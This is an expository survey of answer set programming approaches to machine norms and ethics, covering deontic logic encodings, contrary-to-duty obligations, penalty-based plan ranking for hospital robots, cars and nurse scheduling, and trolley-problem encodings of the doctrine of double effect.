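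Most deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission) define "forbidden" as "obligatory not to". AOPL doesn't connect the two, so a designer who wants them to coincide must add a rule in each direction between `-permitted(e)` and `obl(-e)`. Tummala and Inclezan think Gelfond and Lobo left the link out to allow different interpretations. The drawback is that a norm policy can oblige the robot to enter the ward, because a nurse has ordered it in, and forbid the same action because of the rounds. ASP doesn't treat this as a contradiction, since `obl(go(ward))` and `-permitted(go(ward))` are unrelated atoms, so the conflict goes undetected unless someone checks for it.

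AOPL also attaches obligations only to actions, such as "disinfect the wheels now". It can't directly express "keep the sample below eight degrees", so the designer has to work out which actions that obligation requires in which states.

### Compliant, underspecified and non-compliant actions

A set of norms can leave an action open, as the last row of the table above shows, so "allowed" and "forbidden" aren't enough to classify what an agent does. Tummala and Inclezan use definitions that go back to Gelfond and Lobo. They consider a state together with a *compound action*, the set of actions that the agent performs at the same time in that state. With respect to permissions, the compound action is

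- *strongly compliant* if the norms entail `permitted(e)` for every action `e` in the set;
- *underspecified* if, for every `e` in the set, they entail neither `permitted(e)` nor `-permitted(e)`;
- *non-compliant* if they entail `-permitted(e)` for every `e` in the set.

A program entails a conclusion if the conclusion belongs to every answer set of the program. Under a separate test for obligations, a compound action complies if it includes everything the agent must do and nothing the agent must refrain from doing.

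If the norm policy has exactly one answer set in every state, each single action falls into exactly one of the three classes, but a compound action may fall into none of them. Suppose the robot can page a nurse while it moves, and paging is always permitted. During rounds, with no urgent sample, the robot pages a nurse and drives into the ward. The compound action {`page`, `go(ward)`} is not strongly compliant, because entering the ward is forbidden. It is not underspecified, because the norms determine whether each part is permitted. It is not non-compliant either, because that would require paging to be forbidden too.

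Tummala and Inclezan acknowledge that mixed actions fit no class. A monitor that raises an alarm only for non-compliant actions would therefore miss the robot's entry and any other forbidden action the robot combined with a harmless one. One fix is to call a compound action non-compliant if *some* part of it is forbidden. Another is to classify each part separately, as the `broken` rules do. Inclezan and a colleague also did this in earlier work on planning, where they counted the compliant and non-compliant parts of each plan.

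The definition for obligations doesn't have this problem, because a single failure counts as a violation. If the designer writes the ban as `obl(-go(ward))` instead of `-permitted(go(ward))`, paging a nurse no longer hides the entry. So two statements that look equivalent in English can lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour.

The designer also has to decide how to treat underspecified actions, which no norm covers, such as going to the ward outside the rounds when nothing is urgent. A cautious designer might forbid them, while a permissive one might allow them. AOPL can state either choice as a general default. The permissive choice could be written `open: normally permitted(go(R))`, with `prefer(ban,open)` added so that the ban still wins during rounds.

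### Duties that come from breaking a rule

Some norms apply only to an agent that has already broken another one. The robot must stay out of the ward during rounds, but if it does go in, it should go in quietly. Philosophers call the second requirement a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Such obligations are common, as when people apologise for a broken promise or pay a fine, but they are hard to express in logic.

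Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to classical logic. A formula O*p*, read "it ought to be that *p*", is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, that is, every world in which all duties are met. Three principles of the logic matter here:

- From O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, infer O*q*.
- O*p* and O¬*p* are never both true.
- If *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*.

Roderick Chisholm described the difficulty in 1963 with four sentences that seem perfectly compatible:

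1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O(go).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O(¬tell).
4. He doesn't go: ¬go.

Sentences 1 and 2 give O(tell) by the first principle, and sentences 3 and 4 give O(¬tell) by ordinary logic. The second principle rules out having both, so the four sentences contradict each other. Changing the form of sentence 3 to match sentence 2 removes the contradiction, but the sentence then adds nothing, because O(¬go → ¬tell) already follows from O(go). So does O(¬go → tell), since Jones goes in every ideal world. Obligations in this logic depend only on ideal worlds, so it cannot be used to compare the worlds in which he stays at home.

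Logicians have tried many repairs. One approach is to rank all the possible worlds and find the best ones in which Jones doesn't go. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, note that logics of this type have difficulty with *factual detachment*, the step from "if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" and "he doesn't go" to "he ought not to tell them". An agent needs that step to know what to do. Input/output logics make factual detachment easy by dropping the operator and treating a conditional obligation as an inference rule from a situation to a duty, but their proof systems are still at an early stage of development, according to Piazza and Sabatini (2025) in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*. ASP already has rules with factual detachment and solvers that run them, so it is a natural place to try something similar.

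### Dropping a constraint once the agent has broken it

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, keep obligations as hard constraints but switch each one off when the agent violates it. Their program for Jones has four lines:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line has the form of `wait :- not wait.`, so it discards any candidate in which Jones doesn't go, unless something else in the program establishes `-go`. The last line establishes `-go`, so the duty to go has no effect. The remaining constraint is that he must not tell the neighbours he is going if he isn't. If the program also contains choices that let `tell` be true or false, the solver finds a single answer set, {`-go`, `-tell`}, and no contradiction.

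This encoding is short and gives the right advice to someone who has already failed to go, but it doesn't record that Jones has done something wrong. Gupta and colleagues report that if they delete the last line and let the solver choose whether Jones goes and tells, it finds two acceptable worlds, {`go`, `tell`} and {`-go`, `-tell`}. The program doesn't rank the first above the second. They consider it an advantage that their method needs no notion of a violation, but a hospital would want to know that its robot broke a rule, and would want the robot to prefer a plan that doesn't break one.

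### Giving each norm a cost

Weak constraints supply that preference. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) built a method for encoding norms by working through well-known paradoxes. They learned most from the fence scenario of Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, which combines a contrary-to-duty obligation with an exception. A holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence.

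Standard deontic logic can't represent even the first two rules once there is a fence. Having a white fence logically implies having a fence, so the duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences.

The robot's norms have the same structure. It must not enter the ward during rounds, if it does enter it must enter quietly, and if the sample is urgent it may enter. Entering quietly implies entering, just as a white fence is a fence. Hatschka and colleagues start every encoding from a common core, which in simplified form is:

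```
o(X) | -o(X) :- act(X).
f(X) | -f(X) :- act(X).
do(X) | -do(X) :- act(X).
:- o(X), f(X).
:- o(X), -do(X).
:- f(X), do(X).
:~ o(X). [1@1,o,X]
:~ f(X). [1@1,f,X]
```

For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory (`o`), whether it is forbidden (`f`) and whether the agent does it. The hard constraints rule out guesses in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent omits an obligatory action, or the agent does a forbidden one. The weak constraints add a penalty of 1 at the lowest priority level for each obligation or prohibition, so that optimal answer sets contain no unnecessary ones.

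The norms supply the reasons. Each one is a weak constraint at level 2 that charges for the *absence* of an obligation or prohibition:

```
act(enter).  act(quiet).
do(enter) :- do(quiet).
:~ -f(enter), rounds, not urgent. [1@2,ban]
:~ do(enter), -o(quiet), rounds, not urgent. [1@2,fallback]
```

Here `quiet` stands for entering quietly. Adding different facts gives these results:

| Facts | Optimal answer sets | Cost at level 2 |
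|---|---|---|
| `rounds` | One: entering is forbidden and the robot stays out | 0 |
| `rounds`, `do(enter)` | One: entering quietly is obligatory and the robot does so | 1 |
| `rounds`, `urgent`, `do(enter)` | Two: no obligations, and the robot may be quiet or not | 0 |

All three results agree with common sense. In the second row, the robot can no longer avoid the charge for the missing ban, because the core doesn't allow a prohibition on something the robot has done. It still avoids the charge for the missing fallback duty by entering quietly. The program doesn't derive a duty to enter from the duty to enter quietly, because the rule that connects the two actions doesn't cover obligations.

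It is tempting to treat the fallback duty as one more exception and tell the robot that it may enter if it is quiet. Hatschka and colleagues warn that this loses part of the original ban. In the ward program the effect is drastic. Suppose we replace the two norms with one that contains an exception:

```
:~ -f(enter), rounds, not urgent, not do(quiet). [1@2,ban]
```

With `rounds` as the only fact, entering quietly now incurs no penalty at either level, while staying out incurs a penalty of 1 at level 1 from the prohibition. So the best plan is for the robot to drive quietly into the ward, even though nobody has asked it to go there.

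Under this method, an obligation or prohibition can hold only where the agent respects it, so the answer set for the second row contains `-f(enter)` even though the robot is breaking the ban. The violation appears only in the cost, and a separate rule is needed to record it in the answer set.

Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Intricate norms can produce large programs, and duties to maintain a condition are cumbersome, because one has to find every action that might undermine it. Their example is "See to it that the child stays dry", which may mean keeping the child indoors when it is about to rain. They met a similar problem in the video game Pac-Man when they wanted to forbid the player's character from eating ghosts. Eating isn't a move in the game, so they had to ban moves towards nearby vulnerable ghosts instead.

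### Keeping the ban and the violation side by side

Pedro Cabalar, Agata Ciabattoni and Leendert van der Torre take a different route with *deontic equilibrium logic*. Equilibrium logic extends the definition of answer sets from rules to arbitrary logical formulas, and their version adds obligations and prohibitions that apply only to atoms. "Entering is forbidden" becomes a kind of atom in its own right, and it can be true in the same answer set as "the robot enters". In ordinary ASP, the same idea gives a program like this for the ward:

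```
f(enter) :- rounds, not urgent.
broken(enter) :- f(enter), do(enter).
o(quiet) :- broken(enter).
```

With the facts `rounds` and `do(enter)`, the program derives all three heads, so the ban still holds alongside the violation and the duty that follows from it. If the sample is urgent, the program derives none of them, and the designer doesn't have to repeat the exception in the fallback duty. Adding weak constraints that penalise each broken norm would make the solver prefer compliant plans again.

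The logic also relaxes the principle that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. According to Gupta and colleagues, it rules out that combination for an atom *p* only when further conditions hold, one of which is that *p* can't be derived. So once the robot has entered, conflicting norms about entering no longer make the whole program inconsistent.

Restricting norms to atoms avoids several paradoxes, but it makes the language less expressive. Engesser and Ciabattoni, whose own logic has the same restriction, point out that it blocks Ross's paradox, in which the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. The restriction also rules out legitimate either-or duties, such as a duty to leave the sample in either the lab or the store. Hatschka and colleagues can express those with a weak constraint that imposes a penalty only if neither alternative is obligatory.

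A third approach starts from a logic that researchers had already developed for legal reasoning. *Defeasible deontic logic* has strict rules, defeasible rules and a ranking that settles conflicts between them, much as AOPL does. In outline, a defeasible conclusion holds if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite loses to a stronger one. The logic also has an operator for contrary-to-duty obligations, usually written ⊗. The ward rule would be

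rounds ⇒ O(¬enter) ⊗ O(quiet),

which means that during rounds the robot must not enter, and that if it violates this duty it must enter quietly. The second duty takes effect only if the first was in force and the robot broke it. A stronger rule that permits entry for urgent samples therefore cancels both. Longer chains can express a series of fallbacks, such as paying a fine and then paying interest on the fine.

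*An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) makes the logic available to ASP solvers. Implementations of this kind often use a *metaprogram*, in which the norms are facts and a fixed set of ASP rules defines how norms interact, whatever their content. The designer then doesn't have to encode each exception by hand, but anyone who checks the result has to trust the metaprogram as well as the norms. Of the approaches described here, this one seems the best fit for statutes and regulations with long chains of exceptions and remedies. For a robot with a dozen norms, plain rules like the three above are easier to read and test.

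### When the evidence about the facts conflicts

All these encodings assume that the facts are consistent. Suppose the ward's timetable shows rounds in progress while a camera shows no doctors there. If the designer enters both reports as facts, `rounds` and `-rounds`, the ASP program has no answer set, and even its conclusions about unrelated rooms are lost.

Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, propose MONIR, a format that separates evidence about facts from the norms those facts trigger. It is meant for checking products against technical standards, often before final testing, when design documents and simulations may conflict or lack information. A person or a language model writes the standard in MONIR's format, and a program then evaluates it with the ASP system clingo.

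MONIR marks evidence for and evidence against each fact separately, so a fact can have either, both or neither. A norm whose condition has some evidence for it produces an output, such as "entering is forbidden", unless an exemption applies. The output is a label attached to the norm and has no truth value of its own. The program then compares this label with the evidence about what happened.

Suppose the robot has entered the ward. The four possible states of the evidence about the rounds lead to these results:

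| Evidence that rounds are in progress | State of the ban | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For only | Issued and violated | Non-compliant |
| Against only | Does not apply | Compliant |
| Neither | Pending | Undetermined |
| Both | Contested, but still issued and violated | Non-compliant and conflicted |

The last row shows how the format handles contradictions. Yang and colleagues keep a contested norm in effect with a warning attached, so a reviewer can trace the verdict to the disagreement between the timetable and the camera. The other norms depend on other facts and are unaffected.

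A norm's condition can also refer to the state of another norm, so the fallback duty can take the form "if the robot has violated the ban, it must enter quietly". MONIR labels the resulting output as contrary-to-duty. A robot that enters quietly meets this duty but still gets the verdict "non-compliant", because it has violated the ban.

Conflicting evidence can cancel a ban as well as activate one. If one source marks the sample as urgent and another marks it as routine, the supporting evidence alone is enough to issue the exemption, which lifts the ban. The robot then gets the verdict "conflicted" but not "non-compliant". A hospital might reasonably want a stricter standard for exemptions. This would require changing the format's rules or resolving the conflict before evaluation.

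The evaluation proceeds in stages, settling each exemption before the norm it might cancel. For fixed evidence, it produces exactly one result in polynomial time. This guarantee depends on rejecting some sets of norms, including any in which two norms exempt each other. An ordinary ASP program would give such a pair two answer sets. The problem is harder when evidence is missing and every way of completing it must be considered. Deciding whether some completion leads to non-compliance is NP-complete, and deciding whether every completion leads to compliance is coNP-complete. Yang and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the format works on a real standard or how reliably a language model could translate such a standard into it.

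## Choosing a plan when goals and rules conflict

A planner that allows plans to break norms also needs a way to rank the plans. During the doctors' rounds, the hospital robot can reach the lab in two moves through the ward, which breaks the ban on entering, or in three moves through the hall and the store, which breaks no norms. Weak constraints let the designer state how much the extra move matters compared with the violation.

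### Adding costs or putting one above another

Suppose each move costs 1 and each violation costs 3, both at priority level 1:

```
:~ occ(go(R),T). [1@1,move,T]
:~ broken(A,T). [3@1,norm,A,T]
```

The ward route then has a total penalty of 2 + 3 = 5 and the lawful route has a penalty of 3, so the solver returns the lawful route. In a larger hospital, the lawful route might be longer. If it took five moves, it would tie with the ward route and the solver could return either. If it took six or more, the solver would return the ward route. By choosing a weight of 3, the designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, that keeping out of the ward is worth three extra moves.

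Changing `3@1` to `3@2` moves the violation to a higher priority level. The ward route now has a penalty of 3 at level 2 and the lawful route has none, so the lawful route is preferred at any length that fits within the planning horizon. If several plans tie for first place, all of them are optimal under the language standard from Calimeri and colleagues.

Large enough weights can achieve the same effect at a single level, as *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* explains. If each move has weight 1 and the robot can make at most 20 moves, a violation with weight 21 always outweighs them. But if someone later extends the horizon to 30 steps, they also have to raise the violation's weight, which isn't necessary with separate levels.

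Priority levels can be too rigid, though, because a lower level only breaks ties. *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016) ranks journeys first by how many stretches the traveller must walk through areas with a high crime rating, then by how many buses they take, and then by the distance walked. Someone with these priorities would take five extra buses to avoid one short walk through such an area. Similarly, a hospital robot with its norms at the higher level would cross the whole building to avoid a trivial violation.

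### Behaviour modes

The right ranking may depend on the situation, so some planners let a human controller choose it. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, started from an existing architecture for agents that commit to goals and carry out plans over time. They complained that such agents could only ignore norms altogether or obey them blindly, as if a forbidden action were physically impossible. Their own architecture added settings between these extremes. Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, then defined three *behaviour modes*:

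| Mode | Actions that break a norm | How the planner ranks plans |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Excluded | Highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions, then shortest |
| Normal | Excluded | Shortest, then highest percentage of explicitly permitted actions |
| Risky | Allowed | Shortest |

The exclusions are hard constraints, and each ranking criterion has its own priority level.

*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) adapts the modes to a mining robot on a grid of nine locations. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order. In safe mode, it must also keep to low-risk locations, and its plan has 14 steps. In normal mode, it has to avoid only the high-risk locations, and its plan has 12 steps. In risky mode, it ignores both the risks and the required order, and its plan has only 7 steps.

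The controller can also change the mode partway through. If it switches the robot from safe to normal at step 3 and to risky at step 7, the whole job takes 10 steps. The robot makes a new plan at each switch, and the program evaluates the robot's earlier actions under the mode that applied at the time.

Inclezan, Harders and Tummala (2024), in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let the controller build new modes from measures such as the length of a plan and the number or percentage of its actions in each compliance class. They supply five modes, from "paranoid", which accepts only explicitly permitted actions, to "non-conforming", which looks only for the shortest plan. Their tests show how easily a reasonable measure can produce an unreasonable plan:

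- The paranoid mode found no plan in any of eleven traffic scenarios, because traffic rules mostly say what drivers may not do and don't explicitly permit everything else.
- Some plans had a car driving at 5 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. The planner counted steps and not time, so driving slowly cost nothing.
- In a building with locked doors, the "cautious" mode, which resembles safe mode, chose a ten-step plan when four steps would have been enough. The agent took the longer path just to unlock a door, which the norms explicitly permitted.

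The last problem comes from ranking plans by a percentage. Suppose the hospital's norms explicitly permit the robot to page a nurse but don't mention moving through the hall and the store, so none of the three moves on the lawful route is explicitly permitted. If the robot also pages a nurse seven times on the way, 70% of its ten actions are explicitly permitted, so safe mode ranks this plan above the plain route. Counting forbidden actions instead would avoid the problem, because harmless extra actions can't reduce the count.

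Risky mode has the opposite weakness, since it treats all violations alike. In one traffic example from Tummala and Inclezan, it ranks three plans equally, each of which gets a car to its destination in four drives. In the first, the car fails to stop for pedestrians and possibly runs a red light. In the other two, it enters a street marked "Do not enter" and then either keeps to the 45 mph limit on the last stretch or exceeds it by 20 mph.

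### Attaching penalties to norms

Tummala and Inclezan's framework of December 2025 separates such plans by attaching penalties to norms. The penalties only rank the plans that the solver computes; they don't shape what an agent learns, as penalties in reinforcement learning do. The framework extends the norm language AOPL with statements such as `penalty(ban,3)`, which adds 3 points for each step where the agent breaks the norm labelled `ban`. One norm can have several penalties for different degrees of violation. For example, on roads with a limit below 55 mph, a car gets no points for exceeding the limit by up to 5 mph, 1 point for more than 5 but less than 10, 2 points for 10 to 19, and 3 points for 20 or more.

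All norms now need labels, including strict ones, so that the program can record which of them the agent broke.

A Python program translates the norms into ASP. With the names used for the hospital robot, the main part of the planner looks like this:

```
add_penalty(N,P,T) :- holds(N,T), head(N,neg(permitted(A))),
                      occ(A,T), penalty(N,P).
:~ add_penalty(N,P,T), penalty_priority(L). [P@L,N,T]
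:~ add_time(D,T), time_priority(L). [D@L,T]
```

The first rule works like the earlier `broken` rule for forbidden actions, but it also records the norm and its penalty. Two similar rules cover obligations. The weak constraints then add up the penalties at one priority level and the time taken at another. Time has the higher level in *emergency* mode, and penalties have the higher level in *non-emergency* mode.

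Tummala and Inclezan show the difference with a car that has to cross a small town. The direct route includes a "Do not enter" street, and a school bus has stopped on the other route.

| Mode | Plan | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Four drives, one of them into the "Do not enter" street | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | Five drives and a stop for the school bus | 0 | 67 |

The 15 points come from five violations at 3 points each, one for entering the street and four for speeding. Time is in arbitrary units. A drive takes 5, 10 or 15 units depending on speed, and a stop takes 2.

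The controller can also set a deadline as a hard constraint and minimise penalties among the plans that meet it. This suits the hospital, where the lab needs the sample by a certain time and doesn't benefit from having it sooner. If the deadline allows three steps, the robot takes the lawful route. If it allows only two, the robot goes through the ward and incurs a penalty of 3 points.

Designers have to decide whether an urgent delivery calls for an emergency mode or an exception in the norms. An exception, such as the earlier norm `rush`, cancels the ban, so the robot enters without a violation or penalty. This is better when the hospital has already decided that such entries are acceptable. Emergency mode leaves the ban in force and records that the robot broke it, which is better when someone should review each entry.

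### How the penalties performed

Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with the earlier behaviour modes in two small domains. In the rooms domain, an agent moves through a nine-room building with locked doors, fires and contamination. The traffic domain has 14 locations and 11 rules, and the planner must choose a speed for each drive as well as a route.

| Domain | Framework with penalties | Earlier behaviour modes |
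|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | Under 0.5 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Traffic with six speeds, 10 scenarios | Mostly 4 to 5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Traffic with eleven speeds, 3 scenarios | 12 to 19 seconds | About 1 second |

They think the new framework is faster in the rooms domain because the old one calculates more complicated measures, such as percentages. In the traffic domain, the choice of speed makes the search harder. To optimise, the solver finds a plan, looks for a better one, and repeats this until it proves that there is no better plan. It took 3 to 16 rounds with penalties and 2 to 6 with the old framework, which doesn't refine the speeds.

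A revised version ignores norms about actions the car can't physically carry out at a given step, such as stopping at a place where it isn't. This reduced the times to 4.5 to 6 seconds with eleven speeds, and to about 3 seconds with six. A few seconds is acceptable for planning a delivery across a hospital, but too slow for a car that has to react at a junction.

Designers can also stop the search early. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that assigns hospital nurses to shifts and uses the same kind of penalties. The solver searched indefinitely on one of their test questions, so they set a five-second timeout and used the latest schedule it had found. Such a schedule obeys every hard constraint, but one with a lower total penalty may exist.

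The penalties improved the traffic plans. Cars followed the speed limit more closely in non-emergency mode, and an action that broke two norms incurred both penalties, whereas the old framework counted it as one non-compliant action. However, the group that built both frameworks also chose the scenarios and judged the plans, so the results are evidence that the method works as designed, but much weaker evidence that traffic experts would choose these plans.

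### Where the numbers come from

The choice of plan now depends on the penalties. Tummala and Inclezan say that domain experts and specialists in ethics should set them together, but do not explain how to turn a judgement into a number. They describe their scale of 1 to 3 as an illustration and plan to refine it with ethicists. They also acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and that others, such as the ethics of care, deserve exploration. The next section covers ranking rules based on ethical theories.

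The nurse scheduler shows how hard that step is. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, while ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. Merhout and Inclezan explain that understaffing is a greater threat to the hospital, and that they chose 3 instead of 1 or 2 out of respect for the nurses' needs. These are good reasons for penalizing understaffing more than ignored preferences, but they don't show that 5 and 3 are better than 10 and 3, which would produce different schedules.

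Designers can check a weight by turning it back into a choice that people can judge. Nurses may have no opinion on whether entering the ward should carry a 3-point penalty, but they can say whether the robot should make a four-move detour to stay out. Programs that learn weak constraints from examples could use many such answers to find suitable weights, although they would also learn any inconsistencies in the answers.

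Missing penalties are another problem. *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023), an early outline of the framework, notes that nobody can set a penalty for every possible action and asks whether there should be a default. The rule for `add_penalty` shown above has no default, and it applies only if the program contains a penalty for the violated norm. If a designer adds a norm and forgets its penalty, the planner can break that norm without being penalized. A check that lists prohibitions and obligations without penalties would catch this mistake.

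### When small violations outweigh a grave one

Penalties at the same level add up, so enough minor violations can total more than a serious one. On the traffic scale, driving 8 mph over the limit on four streets adds 4 points and running a red light adds 3. If these were the only two plans in non-emergency mode, the car would run the red light.

The nurse scheduler has the same problem. The penalty is 7 points for assigning only one nurse to a night shift that needs three, and 9 points for ignoring three preferences. If the scheduler had to choose between the two, it would leave one nurse alone on the night shift to satisfy three colleagues' preferences, which is surely not what a hospital wants.

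The total penalties also depend on how the designer divides up the world. The program adds a penalty for each step in which a car speeds, so speeding along a road incurs twice the penalty if the map divides that road into two sections. The robot is penalised only for entering the ward, so it could then wait there throughout the rounds without further penalty.

Ranking norms by seriousness and putting them at different levels stops minor violations from adding up to a major one. A hospital could put patient safety at level 3, ordinary norms at level 2 and travel time at level 1. It would then have to accept any number of ordinary violations to avoid even the slightest violation at level 3. Tummala and Inclezan's basic scheme instead puts all penalties at one level, and the controller only decides whether that level is above or below time.

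*Complex Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (2011) describes a method that avoids adding up different kinds of violation. It keeps the priority levels but uses the weights to sort criteria into groups. At a given level, one plan beats another only if it is at least as good in every group and better in at least one. If red lights and speeding belong to different groups, neither of the car's two plans beats the other, so both count as optimal. The method doesn't require a judgement about how much speeding is as bad as running a red light, but it leaves the choice between the plans to someone else.

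### Turning a penalty into a hard constraint

Tummala and Inclezan do not accept that an agent may trade harm to people against other costs. Their first step is to raise the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians or for moving when a school bus has stopped, for example from 3 points to 50. That isn't enough by itself, because 17 violations at 3 points each would still cost more. In emergency mode, even a penalty of a million points would lose to a single unit of time, since time has the higher level. So they also add a hard constraint:

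```
:- add_penalty(N,P,T), high_penalty(P).
```

No plan in any mode can now include these violations. In one test scenario, pedestrians are crossing at a junction on the car's route. In risky mode the car drives straight through, while in the new framework's emergency mode it stops for them and takes one more step.

This protection is narrow. In the same plan, the car drives at 85 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, right up to the junction where the pedestrians are crossing. The constraint covers the norm about stopping but not the one about speed. The penalty for speeding is at most 3 points per drive, so it is no higher at 85 mph than at 45. To protect pedestrians properly, the designer would have to identify every norm whose violation could injure them and make sure that the norms cover every dangerous action.

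If every available plan harms someone, the hard constraint leaves no answer set and therefore no plan. Tummala and Inclezan respond to this with the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill people whichever way it goes. For such cases, they suggest that the controllers or policymakers replace the hard constraint with a weak one at level 3, above both time and ordinary penalties:

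```
:~ add_penalty(N,P,T), high_penalty(P). [P@3,N,T]
```

The two versions give the same result as long as a harmless plan exists. If none exists, the weak constraint selects the plan with the lowest total of high penalties, so the agent adds up harms to people, which the hard constraint had ruled out.

The choice between them depends largely on what happens when the agent has no plan. A delivery robot that finds no acceptable route can wait in the depot and call a dispatcher, so a hard constraint is a sensible way to keep it out of a quarantined ward. A car moving at speed can't do nothing, so it needs a way to choose the least harmful action. The nurse scheduler falls between these cases. Merhout and Inclezan penalize understaffing but use a hard constraint to forbid a shift with no nurses at all. If an outbreak left too few staff to cover every shift, the program would return no schedule,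 even though the hospital would still need one.

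## Encoding moral dilemmas and choices under uncertainty

A designer who attaches penalties to norms has already made the moral judgement and gives the program only the result. Some researchers have tried to put more of the judgement into the program by writing an ethical principle as rules, describing a situation separately, and using the solver to compute which actions the principle permits.

The usual test is the trolley problem. A runaway train is heading for five workmen. In the *switch* case, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *push* case, the agent can push an onlooker off a bridge into the train's path, which will kill the onlooker and stop the train. Most people accept the first action and reject the second, although each kills one person and saves five.

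To encode the problem, a programmer has to settle four things that a verbal description can leave vague:

- the options, including whether the agent may do nothing;
- the causal model, which determines what each option leads to;
- the events that count as harm;
- the principle that judges the options.

Most of these programs encode the *doctrine of double effect*, which covers actions with both good and bad effects. In the version given in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), such an action is permissible if the act itself is good or indifferent, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the agent intends only the good effect, and the good effect is at least as great as the bad one. Pushing the onlooker is not permissible because his death is the means of stopping the train.

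### Labelling the killing by hand

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote a separate program for each of six trolley cases. In the program for the push case, whatever the agent shoves lands on the track. It stops the train if it is heavy, and it dies if it is human. One more rule, here in slightly simplified notation, labels the outcome:

```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) :- human(P), stop_train(P), kill(N).
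```

The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing. The program for the switch case instead uses `ni_kill`, for an unintentional one. A constraint discards every option that ends in an intentional killing, and a preference then selects the remaining option with the least bad outcome. Watching while the five die is always an option, so the agent throws the switch in the switch case but only watches in the push case, where the constraint rules out pushing the onlooker. In a variant of the push case, a heavy rock stands beside the onlooker, and the agent may push the rock, which saves the five and kills nobody.

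The verdicts agreed with those most people give in surveys, but Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has supplied the answer. Nothing in the body of this rule shows that the killing is intentional, and the same conditions could equally have led to `ni_kill`. Each new case also needs a new program. Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019) likewise complain that Pereira and Saptawijaya's later work offers no general method for dilemmas.

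### Deriving the verdict from causes

Berreby and colleagues' own program separates the facts from the ethics. It describes the world in a version of the *event calculus*, a notation in which events start and end fluents. Some events are actions, and others happen automatically once their preconditions hold. The train moves automatically from one section of track to the next, and if it reaches a section with people on it, a `crash` occurs, killing them and stopping the train.

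The program then traces chains of causes, in which an event causes the fluents it starts and a fluent causes the events for which it is a precondition. Berreby and colleagues avoid the simpler definition that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. That definition fails if Suzy breaks a bottle with a stone while Billy stands ready to throw another, because Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break even though it would have broken without her.

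Prevention is harder to define because it concerns an event that never happened. In their program, one event prevents a second event if it removes a condition on the path to the second event, all the other conditions were in place, and the second event does not occur.

An event counts as harmful if it ends a fluent that the designer has listed as a right, such as being alive. With simpler names and without the time steps, the rule that decides the push case is:

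```
forbidden(Act) :- leads_to(Act,Harm1), harmful(Harm1),
                  prevents(Harm1,Harm2), harmful(Harm2).
```

The rule forbids an action that causes one harmful event that prevents another. Berreby and colleagues show that, in the answer set for the push, the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five, so the push is impermissible. In the switch case, throwing the switch itself prevents the crash with the five, and the death on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule does not forbid the action. The program derives both results without any statement about which killing is intentional. A rule that only compared the numbers of deaths would permit both actions.

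Berreby and colleagues' program states its premises explicitly, so a reader can find some that a description in English might have hidden. For example, it equates intending an event with using it as a means. An agent who throws the switch because he wants the man on the side track dead therefore gets the same verdict as one who regrets the death.

The program also omits the option of doing nothing. The choice rule makes the agent either push or switch, so the single answer set shows that switching is permissible and pushing is not, but not that switching is better than doing nothing. If there were five people on the side track and one on the main track, the program would forbid both actions and have no answer set, although the agent could do nothing.

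### The same facts under different principles

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the ethical part of its framework into two models. A model of the Good determines how valuable each event is, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. A designer can replace either model without changing the description of the world or the causal rules.

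One example is a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments. In the Gamma treatment, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| For every 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Dead | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Cured minus dead | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Permissible under act utilitarianism? | No | No | Yes |
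| Permissible under double effect? | No | Yes | No |

*Act utilitarianism* permits only the action with the best overall consequences, measured here as cures minus deaths. Double effect rules out Alpha because its harm outweighs its benefit, and Gamma because the deaths are a means to the cures.

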